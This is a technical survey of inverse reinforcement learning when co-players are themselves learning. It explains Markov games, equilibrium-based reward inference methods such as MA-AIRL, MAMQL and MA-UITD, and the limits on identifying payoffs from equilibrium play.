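# Inferring rewards and strategies from play when the other players are unknown and still learning

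## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes and what other players change

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. It looks for a reward function, meaning the numbers an agent tries to maximise, that would account for the agent's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised every reward function that fits a given policy. Researchers have since applied the idea to taxi drivers and share-trading programs.

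Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observer, who does the inferring, knows how the agent's surroundings respond to each action, and that these responses don't change. This is mostly true of roads but often false of other agents, because they learn. Any other agent in the interaction is a co-player, called a partner if it shares the agent's interests and an opponent if their interests may conflict. Once a co-player starts adjusting its behaviour, the same action by the agent no longer has the same consequences, and an observer who misses this can get the agent's motives wrong.

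### The problem with one agent

The usual model of a single agent is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, which brings a reward and leads to a new state $s'$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and it depends on nothing earlier than the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, also called a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's objective as its expected return,

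$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

In the inverse problem, the observer knows all of this except $r$ and also has some record of the agent's behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) still follows this convention, assuming access to the transition function and treating only the reward as missing.

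Ng and Russell's optimality condition makes it plain how much work the transition function does. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and label the actions so that the agent's policy always takes $a_1$. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state, $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $P_a(i)$ for its row for state $i$. In the form in which Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, the policy is optimal if and only if

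$$\big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

for every state $i$ and every other action $a$. The part on the right, $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, is the value of each state: the discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it sticks to its policy. The bracket on the left compares where $a_1$ leads with where $a$ leads. So the condition holds when no single departure from the policy would take the agent to better states on average. Checking it requires the transition probabilities of every action, including actions the agent never took.

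An observer who is wrong about what the actions do can infer the opposite of the agent's preference. Suppose there are two states, and $a_1$ always leads to state 2 and $a_2$ always leads to state 1. Always taking $a_1$ is optimal exactly when $R(2) \ge R(1)$. If the observer has the effects of the two actions swapped, the same behaviour implies $R(1) \ge R(2)$.

The observer can estimate the transition probabilities from data instead of knowing them in advance. Komanduru and Honorio proved that, with $n$ states and $k$ actions, on the order of $(n^2/\beta^2)\log(nk)$ samples are enough to recover a reward that makes the observed policy optimal in the true environment. $\beta$ measures how clearly some suitable reward can separate the agent's actions from the alternatives, and the number of samples required grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. The guarantee assumes that the transition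 probabilities are the same for all samples. If they drift, more data only improves the estimate of their average.

Real agents are also not perfectly optimal, and maximum entropy methods allow for that. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every path $\zeta$ through the environment a probability that rises exponentially with its total reward:

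$$P(\zeta \mid \theta, T) \approx \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta,T)} \prod_{t} T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The vector $f_\zeta$ counts features along the path (such as miles of motorway or left turns), $\theta$ holds the reward weight of each feature, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Fitting adjusts $\theta$ until the model's predicted feature counts match those in the data. To compute the predicted counts, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the path to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the agent visits each state. Both passes multiply by the transition probabilities $T$, so an error in $T$ causes errors in the inferred weights.

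Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On average, their predicted routes matched the drivers' actual routes for 78.79% of the distance, compared with 72.38% for a model that picked the fastest route. The setting was close to ideal for the method because the road map was known and fixed. The features covered road type, speed, lanes and turns, and the model did not include other drivers.

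The formula above is an approximation that works when randomness in the transitions has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer describe the later causal version, which removes this restriction by conditioning each choice only on what the agent knows at the time. The causal version is the safer starting point in games, because a co-player who randomises makes the transitions random in a way that affects the agent's behaviour.

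### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even an observer with a perfect model and unlimited data cannot determine the reward uniquely. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies Ng and Russell's condition for any policy, and multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change any decision. Komanduru and Honorio show geometrically that if some reward makes the observed policy strictly better than its alternatives, then infinitely many do, even when rescaled copies are counted as the same. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour.

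Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Reward shaping is a change to a reward function that leaves the agent's behaviour the same, so observation cannot detect it. The best-known form uses a potential $\Phi$, an arbitrary number attached to each state:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along an endless path, with discounting and a bounded potential, the extra terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ignoring discounting, it is like paying a driver a bonus for entering the city centre and taking it back on the way out. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policy, and that no other added reward is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.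 *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

Other differences between rewards matter a good deal. Gleave and Toyer point out that two rewards can both explain everything the agent did and still imply different actions in states it never reached. This is a practical problem when predicting the agent's behavior in a new situation, and in a game, a new opponent is enough to create one.

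*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) offers a partial solution for agents whose choices include the randomness that maximum entropy models assume. Watching such an agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments recovers the reward up to a constant.

### Putting other players into the environment

A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends the decision process to several agents who act at once. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines it by the number of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ and a reward function $R_i$ for each agent. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the actions of all the agents.

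From one agent's point of view, the others can be averaged into the scenery. Let $\pi_j^k$ be co-player $j$'s policy at stage $k$ of its learning, and let $a_{-i}$ stand for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. If the co-players choose independently, the transition function that agent $i$ faces is

$$T_i^{k}(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{k}(a_j \mid s)\Big]\, T(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

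*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses this construction for players who may only partially observe the state, and builds each player's average reward the same way. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the two-player version. As long as the co-players' policies stay fixed, $T_i$ is an ordinary transition function and all single-agent methods apply to it.

Now let the co-players learn. Subtracting one stage from the next gives

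$$T_i^{k+1} - T_i^{k} = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{k+1}(a_j \mid s) - \prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{k}(a_j \mid s)\Big]\, T(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The rules of the game, $T$, are the same at both stages, but the bracket is nonzero whenever the co-players' mix of actions in that state has changed. So the agent's transition function changes when its co-players learn, unless their actions don't affect the next state or the changes cancel out. If one co-player shifts a tenth of its probability from one action to another, the probability of any next state changes by at most ten percentage points. A co-player that learns slowly therefore causes little error over a short record, but possibly a lot over a long one.

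*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can also change while its own policy and the game stay the same, solely because other players have updated their policies. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the same effect among teammates.

Another problem besides drift is that a co-player usually learns from what the agent does. Its next policy then depends on the history of play, so the current state no longer contains everything relevant to the future. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe this as a loss of the Markov property. This affects Ng and Russell's condition, which compares the agent's action with the actions it passed over. Against a learner, the consequences of a passed-over action include whatever the learner would have learned from it, and an averaged transition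 function omits those effects.

An observer can sometimes reasonably ignore these complications. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of a stock market with many traders, whose activities partly cancel out, so any one trader can treat the rest as a random process. They contrast it with cryptocurrency trading, which they describe as dominated by a few large players who have to consider each other's strategies.

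### A player who looks indifferent

One example is a repeated game with two actions and a single state, so the co-player affects the player only through the payoffs. The player earns 1 when its action matches the co-player's and 0 otherwise. The co-player plays action 1 for 50 rounds and then action 2 for 50 rounds. The player knows about the switch in advance and switches at the same time.

An observer who ignores the co-player sees an agent choose each of two options 50 times. If the agent is optimal, both options must be equally good, since it chose both. If choices follow the maximum entropy model, equal frequencies mean $e^{r(1)} = e^{r(2)}$, so $r(1) = r(2)$. Under either assumption, the observer concludes that the agent is indifferent, although it had a strict preference in each of the 100 rounds.

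The conclusion is correct about the averages. The co-player split its play evenly over the whole record, so each action was worth 0.5 per round on average. But an indifferent agent that chose by coin toss would have earned about 50 in total, while this agent earned 100.

An observer who writes down the co-player's action next to the player's has no difficulty. Whenever the co-player chose 1 the player chose 1, and likewise for 2, so matching must pay at least as well as not matching. The size of the payoff is still unknown, and so is any bonus that depends on the co-player's action alone, since such a bonus would not alter the player's choice. What settled the question was the switch. Had the co-player stuck to action 1 throughout, nobody could have told a taste for matching from a taste for action 1. This is Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's point about different environments in miniature: a changing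 co-player supplies them for free, provided the observer keeps track of the changes. (A player without warning would switch a few rounds late, and those rounds would look like a preference for mismatching. Methods for observing learners exist largely to interpret such rounds.)

### What an observer might assume about the players

The observer needs an account of how the players choose, as well as a record of everyone's actions. Lin, Adams and Beling argue that the actions alone cannot supply this account. Several standard ideas can be used to provide it.

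A best response is a policy that earns a player the highest expected payoff when all the other players' policies stay fixed. In the matching game, the best response is to do whatever the co-player is doing. Players who are learning sometimes make the observer's mistake of treating the others as if they were not adapting. In fictitious play, as Murphy describes it, each player best-responds to the past frequencies of the others' actions. The players' average strategies still converge to equilibrium in finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

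A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If two players each get a reward of 1 when their actions match, then both playing action 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both playing action 2. An observer who assumes equilibrium still doesn't know which of the two to expect.

No-regret learning is a weaker assumption. A player's regret after $n$ rounds is the payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the payoff the player got, and a no-regret learner's average regret per round ends up at zero or below. In the 100-round example, the best single action earns 50. The player who matched every time had a regret of −50, while a player who repeated action 1 would have had a regret of 0. Both records are compatible with no-regret learning, which shows how little the assumption rules out.

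Soft policy improvement describes a single step of learning. The player updates its policy so that each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, $\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the value estimated under the old policy. After the update, an action is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose estimated value is one unit lower.

The Stackelberg value is the best average payoff a player can get by committing to a strategy when the other player best-responds to it. Suppose both players are rewarded for choosing the same action, and the player who commits gets 2 if both choose action 1 and 1 if both choose action 2. If that player commits to action 1, the other will choose it too, and the committed player gets 2 a round, although both playing action 2 is also an equilibrium.

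### Single-agent and multi-agent inference in simulated soccer

*Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) tests how much worse inverse learning does when it treats an opponent as part of the environment. Two players move on a 4×5 grid, and each tries to carry the ball into the other's goal squares or to shoot from a distance. If they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. The game has 800 states and is zero-sum, so the minimax strategies that both players follow form an equilibrium.

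Lin, Beling and Cogill gave the observer both players' policies and had it recover one player's rewards. The single-agent method averaged the opponent's policy into the transition function, as in the formula above, and searched for a reward that made the remaining player's policy optimal. The multi-agent method searched for a reward under which neither player could gain by deviating. Both methods started from the same three kinds of prior guess about the rewards. The weak prior only valued having the ball, the medium prior placed the goals somewhere along the correct edge of the pitch, and the strong prior had the right goal squares.

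Two simulated players then competed, one using a strategy derived from the single-agent rewards and the other a strategy derived from the multi-agent rewards. They played 5,000 rounds at each of three ball-exchange probabilities. If both sets of rewards had been accurate, the players should have been evenly matched. Of the games that had a winner, the player with multi-agent rewards won 100% under both the weak and the strong prior, at every setting. Under the medium prior, it won 77.13% when the ball never changed hands on contact, 63.23% at the original probability of 0.6, and 62.30% when the ball always changed hands.

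The direction of the result is clear enough, but its size is harder to interpret. The single-agent method did worse with a strong prior than with a medium one, which is strange, and Lin, Beling and Cogill do not explain why. The multi-agent method also had extra information, since it correctly assumed that the opponent was playing well too, and in this game the opponent's choices give evidence about the same rewards. One reason they suggest for the gap, which recalls the matching game, is that good strategies in games often randomise and single-agent inference handles randomising badly. A lone optimal agent mixes between two actions only if it is indifferent between them, whereas a soccer player may mix to stay unpredictable.

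Both policies in the soccer experiment were fixed and fully known to the observer. The single-agent method therefore had a correct, unchanging averaged transition function, and it still failed. It would not have had such a function if a co-player had still been learning, but the experiment did not test that case.

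## Learning rewards from players assumed to be in equilibrium

The observer in the soccer experiment had both players' policies and the rules of the game. More often an observer has only a record of play, and no formula for how the game responds to the players' actions (the transition function). Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to infer a separate reward function for each player from such a record. Their method, MA-AIRL, doesn't require the transition function, but it does require running the game. It also assumes that the recorded players had reached a kind of equilibrium.

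Exact Nash equilibrium is a poor assumption for inferring rewards, because real players make mistakes. Suppose two players each earn 1 when their actions match, and they settle on action 1. In 200 rounds, one of them plays action 2 three times by mistake. Even though this player chose action 1 in the other 197 rounds, an observer who assumes exact Nash play has to conclude that the player is indifferent between the two actions, because otherwise those three rounds would have had probability zero. The maximum entropy models of the previous section avoid this by making bad actions unlikely instead of impossible, and MA-AIRL extends them to games.

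### A noisy equilibrium

Economists already had a noisy equilibrium, the logistic quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. In it, each player picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's expected return. But this equilibrium defines the players' policies only implicitly, as the solution to a set of equations in which each policy depends on the others. To fit rewards to data, Yu and colleagues wanted a definition they could use to derive the probability of each combination of actions from the rewards.

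Their answer is the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, which they define by a procedure. In a one-shot game, start from any combination of actions. Then go round the players, and let each one redraw its action while the others' actions stay fixed, with probabilities

$$P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i(a_i,a_{-i})}}{\sum_{a_i'} e^{\lambda r_i(a_i',a_{-i})}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how rational the players are. When it is near zero, they choose almost at random, and as it grows, their choices approach best responses. If the redrawing goes on forever, the frequencies of the combinations settle to a distribution that doesn't depend on the starting point, and this distribution is the equilibrium.

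In the matching game with $\lambda = 1$, each redraw produces a match with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%. In the long run each of the two matching pairs comes up about 37% of the time and each mismatched pair about 13%. This single distribution covers both of the game's Nash equilibria, so the observer doesn't have to guess between them.

For a Markov game, the same procedure runs backwards from the last time step. In the formula, $Q_i$ replaces the reward $r_i$, where $Q_i$ is $r_i$ plus the player's expected future reward and a bonus for keeping its future choices random.

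Under the definition, each player responds to the others' current actions, which nobody can observe when everyone moves at once. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, point out that a player can therefore only act on a belief about what the others will do. In the matching example, each player uses each action half the time, so players choosing independently would match in 50% of rounds, and reaching 73% requires some means of coordination.

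When all players share one reward, their redrawing rules are compatible, meaning that a single joint distribution has all of them as its conditional probabilities. When rewards differ, as they do when players have opposed interests, the rules may conflict. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and cite results suggesting that the mismatch is small when the rules come from a large dataset, but it isn't always small. Suppose player A wants to match player B's action, B wants to mismatch, $\lambda$ is 1, and they redraw in random order. A's redraws produce matches 73% of the time and B's produce them 27% of the time, so they match in half of the rounds. In the resulting data, A's two actions are equally likely given B's action, even though A's rule was to match B 73% of the time.

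### Fitting the rewards

Ideally the observer would choose the reward functions that make the recorded joint actions most probable. There is no closed formula for the equilibrium distribution, so Yu and colleagues maximise a pseudolikelihood instead:

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \log \pi_i\big(a_i^{m,t} \mid a_{-i}^{m,t}, s^{m,t};\, \omega_i\big).$$

Here $m$ runs over the recorded trajectories, $t$ over time steps and $i$ over players, and $\omega_i$ are the parameters of player $i$'s reward function. Each term is the log-probability of one player's action given the others' simultaneous actions. In the matching game, a record with 73% matches gives an estimated reward difference of $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$, which is correct.

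Yu and colleagues prove that with enough independent trajectories this objective has a solution close to the one the full likelihood would give. The last step of the proof assumes that the conditional probabilities in the data equal those in the redrawing rules. This assumption holds when the players share a reward, but it fails for A and B above, where the estimate for A is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, as if A didn't care about matching. The theoretical case for the method is therefore stronger for partners than for opponents.

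### The discriminator and the training loop

In a game with many time steps, even these conditional probabilities involve a sum over all possible trajectories. MA-AIRL estimates the sum by sampling, as Finn, Levine and Abbeel had done for single agents in 2016. For each player it trains a policy $q_i$ that imitates the recorded player, and also a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier that outputs the probability that a given transition came from the record and not from the imitator:

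$$D_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_i} + q_i(a_i \mid s)}.$$

The observer already knows $q_i$, so only $f_i$ has to be learned. If the imitator takes an action with probability 0.2 and $e^{f_i}$ is 0.6, the discriminator assigns a 75% probability that the transition is genuine. Once the imitation is perfect, the best possible discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so $f_i = \log q_i$. At that point $f_i$ approximates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the player's alternatives in that state.

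An advantage includes future consequences, so it isn't yet a reward. MA-AIRL therefore splits $f_i$ into two parts:

$$f_i(s,a,s') = g_i(s,a) + \gamma\, h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

The terms in $h_i$ have the same form as the potential-based reward shaping in the previous section. They are meant to absorb whatever shaping can explain, leaving $g_i$ as the estimated reward. For single agents, Fu, Luo and Levine showed in 2017 that this structure recovers the true reward up to a constant under suitable assumptions. Yu and colleagues use the same structure for games but do not prove a corresponding theorem.

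Training goes as follows:

1. Pretrain each imitating policy by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the recorded actions from the recorded states.
2. Let the current policies play the game together, and store the trajectories.
3. Draw a batch of transitions from these trajectories and another from the record.
4. For each player, adjust $g_i$ and $h_i$ so that $D_i$ separates the two batches better.
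5. For each player, improve $q_i$ by reinforcement learning, using $\log D_i - \log(1-D_i)$ as the reward. This equals $f_i - \log q_i$, so it favours actions with a high $f_i$ and penalises becoming too predictable.
6. Go back to step 2 until the policies and rewards stop changing. The output is a policy and a reward function $g_i$ for each player.

### What sampling replaces

The transition function contributes the same factor to a recorded trajectory's probability for all candidate rewards, so it cancels in that part of the comparison. It still affects how often a set of policies would reach each state, which step 2 measures by playing them. The observer therefore needs only a simulator, not explicit transition probabilities.

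Some newer methods need the transition function. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) uses it to recover rewards from estimated values in Markov games. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the players' rationality, $\lambda$, together with their rewards, and its error bound for Markov games assumes known dynamics. MA-AIRL sets $\lambda$ to 1, which is harmless if all players are equally noisy and only relative rewards matter, because doubling $\lambda$ and halving every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) nevertheless lists the assumption of a specific amount of randomness as a common drawback of multi-agent methods.

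Sampling does not correct for recorded players who are still learning. Yu and colleagues assume that the players form one unique equilibrium and that every trajectory is an independent draw from it. The behaviour being imitated must therefore stay fixed, although the imitating policies change during training. Suppose two players whose rewards never change learn to match, and their rate of matching climbs steadily from 50% to 90% over the record. Pooling all the rounds gives a rate of 70%, which implies a reward difference of about 0.8. The first rounds alone would imply a difference of zero, and the last rounds 2.2.

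### The 2019 results

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) introduced the baseline, MA-GAIL. It also trains imitating policies against one discriminator per player and treats the game as a black box. But it starts from Nash equilibrium, and its discriminator has no special form. As the imitation improves, the discriminator's output tends to one half for every action, so no reward function can be recovered from it.

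Yu and colleagues tested both methods on three small simulated tasks. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker that is told the goal has to direct a listener that can move. In keep-away, one agent heads for a target landmark while an adversary that isn't told which landmark is the target tries to block it. The recordings were 200 episodes of 50 steps each, played by reinforcement learning agents trained on the true rewards.

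MA-AIRL imitated the recorded players slightly better than MA-GAIL did. In navigation its average return was −47.5, compared with −52.8 for MA-GAIL, −43.2 for the recorded players and −391.3 for random play. In communication both methods were within about 0.1 of the recorded players. In keep-away the differences were also small, mostly within the spread between training runs.

The gap in reward recovery was larger. Yu and colleagues measured the linear correlation between inferred and true rewards, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a constant. MA-AIRL reached 0.88 in navigation and 0.85 in communication, compared with 0.56 and 0.61 for MA-GAIL. In keep-away, the competitive task, MA-AIRL averaged 0.69 over the two players and MA-GAIL averaged 0.45. MA-AIRL's lower correlation there is consistent with the weaker theory for opponents, but a single task can't establish the cause. During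 training in navigation, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and then fell sharply, while MA-AIRL's stayed high.

In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the method on three cooperative movement tasks with 5 to 20 agents and found that it performed worse as they added agents. They got better results by adding rotated and mirrored copies of the recorded play, which is valid when the task looks the same from every direction. With real wheeled robots, the modified version cut the total distance travelled by 13% in a gathering task and by 17% in a pursuit task.

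### Inverse Q-learning

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, dropped the contest between imitator and discriminator. Their method, MAMQL, learns for each player the value of its own action, averaged over what the others are likely to do:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \bar Q_i}$. Players no longer have to respond to actions they can't observe, which was the awkward feature of the 2019 definition. $\bar Q_i$ uses the same averaging as the previous section, where fixed co-players become part of the environment. Each player's problem becomes a single-agent one, so Haynam and colleagues could apply IQ-Learn, an existing single-agent method. Its objective raises the reward that $\bar Q_i$ implies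 for the recorded actions and holds down the estimated value of the states that the current policies visit. A penalty stops the implied rewards from growing without limit.

MAMQL fits the reward function separately. The averaged values measure what each of a player's actions is worth on average, and the fit uses them to find a reward over joint actions that has the right averages. With two players and five actions each, this gives 5 constraints per state on 25 unknown rewards, so the result depends a good deal on the regularisation. MAMQL can learn from recorded play alone, but Haynam and colleagues got better results by letting the current policies play the game during training, as MA-AIRL does.

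They used three simulated tasks. In Gems, a grid world of their own, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or purple gems worth 6 that they can only pick up together. In Overcooked, two cooks make and deliver onion soup. The third is a four-way road junction where each of four cars gains 2 for arriving and loses 4 for crashing. The average returns were:

| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Junction |
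| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded players | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the recorded players' return in two tasks and earned a little over half of it in Overcooked. It converged after 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, while the joint-action version of IQ-Learn took 31,000 to 45,000. MA-AIRL is listed at 100,000 in every task, which, given its returns, is probably where training stopped rather than where it converged. Haynam and colleagues also report that MAMQL recovered rewards 3 to 300 times better than the baselines, measured by squared error. All the recorded players were artificial, and MAMQL requires a discrete set of actions.

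### A comparison in 2026

Zhang and colleagues ran both methods against their own, MA-UITD, in October 2026. Theirs never plays the game. It works from a fixed record and estimates, for each of a player's actions, which features of future states tend to follow, averaging over whatever the other players did in the data. The reward is a weighted sum of those features. They compared the methods on a two-agent version of cooperative navigation and on a modified Gems:

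| Method | Navigation return | Navigation reward correlation | Gems return | Gems reward correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded players | −21.6 | – | 3.58 | – |
| MA-AIRL | −22.1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −28.1 | −0.14 | 2.59 | 0.14 |
| MA-UITD | −21.8 | 0.94 | 2.95 | 0.71 |

MA-AIRL does much better in navigation here than its 2025 scores suggest, and MAMQL does worse. Developers tend to tune their own method best, so MA-UITD's lead also deserves some caution, although Zhang and colleagues say they searched the settings of all three methods.

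In Gems, MAMQL imitated the players fairly well even though the rewards it learned hardly correlate with the true ones, so good imitation is weak evidence that a method has found what the players want. The low correlation does not necessarily contradict the small squared errors reported in 2025. Most moves in Gems earn nothing, so a reward function that stays close to zero everywhere would have a small squared error and could still correlate poorly with the true rewards.

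MA-AIRL's failure in Gems is probably related to its equilibrium assumption. Half of the recorded play was fully cooperative and half fully competitive, so no single equilibrium had produced it. Half of the gems collected in the recorded play were purple, but MA-AIRL's policies never collected a purple gem. The share was 51% for MAMQL and 45% for MA-UITD.

Zhang and colleagues also applied MA-UITD to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. Over training, the pairs had developed stable roles, with one mouse leading and the other following. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mostly on where they were, while the followers' rose steeply when they were close to their partner. There is no true reward to check this against, and the researchers had only allowed rewards to depend on positions and distance. MA-UITD still assumes that the joint policy stays fixed, so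 it relies on these roles being stable. In a record from early training, when the mice were still working out who would lead, a single fixed reward for each mouse would have had to account for both the old behaviour and the new.

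## How much equilibrium play reveals about payoffs

The methods in the previous section return one reward function per player, but many others usually fit the same play equally well. Take a game with two actions for each player, in which both players choose either action half the time, independently of each other. Suppose an observer knows these frequencies exactly and also knows that the players are in Nash equilibrium. The row player's payoffs are:

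| | Column player plays 1 | Column player plays 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row player plays 1 | $a$ | $b$ |
| Row player plays 2 | $c$ | $d$ |

Action 1 earns the row player $(a+b)/2$ on average and action 2 earns $(c+d)/2$. The row player uses both, so neither can be better than the other:

$$a+b=c+d.$$

The observer can conclude only that the row player's payoffs satisfy $a+b=c+d$. This holds for a player who wants to match ($a=d=1$, $b=c=0$), one who wants to mismatch ($b=c=1$, $a=d=0$), and one who is indifferent between all outcomes ($a=b=c=d$). It also holds for the payoffs 5, −3, 0 and 2. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the observer already has the exact frequencies.

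Unequal mixing reveals slightly more. If the column player chooses action 1 with probability $q$, the condition becomes $q(a-c)=(1-q)(d-b)$. With $q=0.75$, $d-b$ is three times $a-c$, so the row player has three times as much at stake when the column player chooses action 2. But the observer still can't tell whether the row player wants to match or mismatch. The row player's own frequencies don't appear in the equation, because they constrain the column player's payoffs.

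### The feasible reward set in Markov games

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the feasible reward set of a Markov game as all the reward functions under which the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium. They describe this set explicitly for pure equilibria, in which each player always takes the same action in a given state. As long as the co-players take their equilibrium actions, player $i$'s reward must have the form

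$$R_i(s,a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')-A_i(s,a),$$

where $P$ is the transition function, $V_i$ is any function of the state, and $A_i$ is zero for the observed action and zero or more for the player's other actions. The terms in $V_i$ are reward shaping, and $A_i$ is the cost of deviating.

When a co-player does anything else, player $i$'s reward can take any value. (The lemma as printed fixes these values too, but the definition and the example that follows it leave them free.) With three players and five actions each, 120 of a player's 125 rewards in each state are free.

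Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the consequences with a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting stag together. The observer sees both of them hunt stag. The table gives one hunter's payoffs in such a game, next to an alternative that also fits the observation:

| Hunter's choice | Co-player's choice | True payoff | Feasible alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag | Stag | 3 | 2 |
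| Hare | Stag | 0 | 2 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | −1 |
| Hare | Hare | 1 | −10 |

If the co-player switches to hare, the real hunter will switch too, because hare then gives it 1 and stag gives it 0. The alternative payoffs predict that it will stay with stag. The observer could require the inferred rewards to preserve all of the game's equilibria, but it has seen only one, and computing even one is intractable in general Markov games.

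### What entropy regularisation adds

Entropy regularisation gives each player a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature $\tau$, which is the inverse of the rationality $\lambda$ in the previous section. Let $\mu$ be player 1's policy and $\nu$ player 2's. In equilibrium,

$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)R(s,a,b)=\tau\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a,b)V(s').$$

The left-hand side is player 1's average reward for action $a$ against player 2's mix. An action's frequency now shows how much better or worse it is than the others, whereas in an exact equilibrium all the actions in use are equally good. But the equation only determines player 1's average reward over player 2's actions. In the equal-mixing game, the logarithms for both actions are equal, so the equation again reduces to $a+b=c+d$.

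Extra assumptions can help narrow down the payoffs. In the stag hunt, suppose the observer knows that both hunters have the same payoffs and that their rationality levels are 0.5 and 1. The less rational hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. These frequencies give two different equations in the same two unknowns, and solving them shows that stag beats hare by 3 against a stag hunter, while hare beats stag by 1 against a hare hunter. This rules out the alternative in the table, although the four payoffs remain unknown.

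Freihaut and Ramponi also say that regularisation makes the equilibrium unique. This is true of zero-sum games, but in coordination games it is true only if play is random enough. If both hunters had a rationality of 5, there would be one equilibrium in which they almost always hunt stag and another in which they do so less than 1% of the time. An observer could then have the right payoffs and still not know which equilibrium to expect from new players.

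In practice the observer has to estimate the transitions and the policies. Writing estimates with hats, Freihaut and Ramponi bound the resulting error in the reward by

$$\frac{1}{\nu(b\mid s)\,\hat\nu(b\mid s)}\Big(\tau\,\big|\log\mu-\log\hat\mu\big|+\gamma\max_{b}\Big|\sum_{s'}V(s')(P-\hat P)\Big|+R_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(\nu,\hat\nu)\Big).$$

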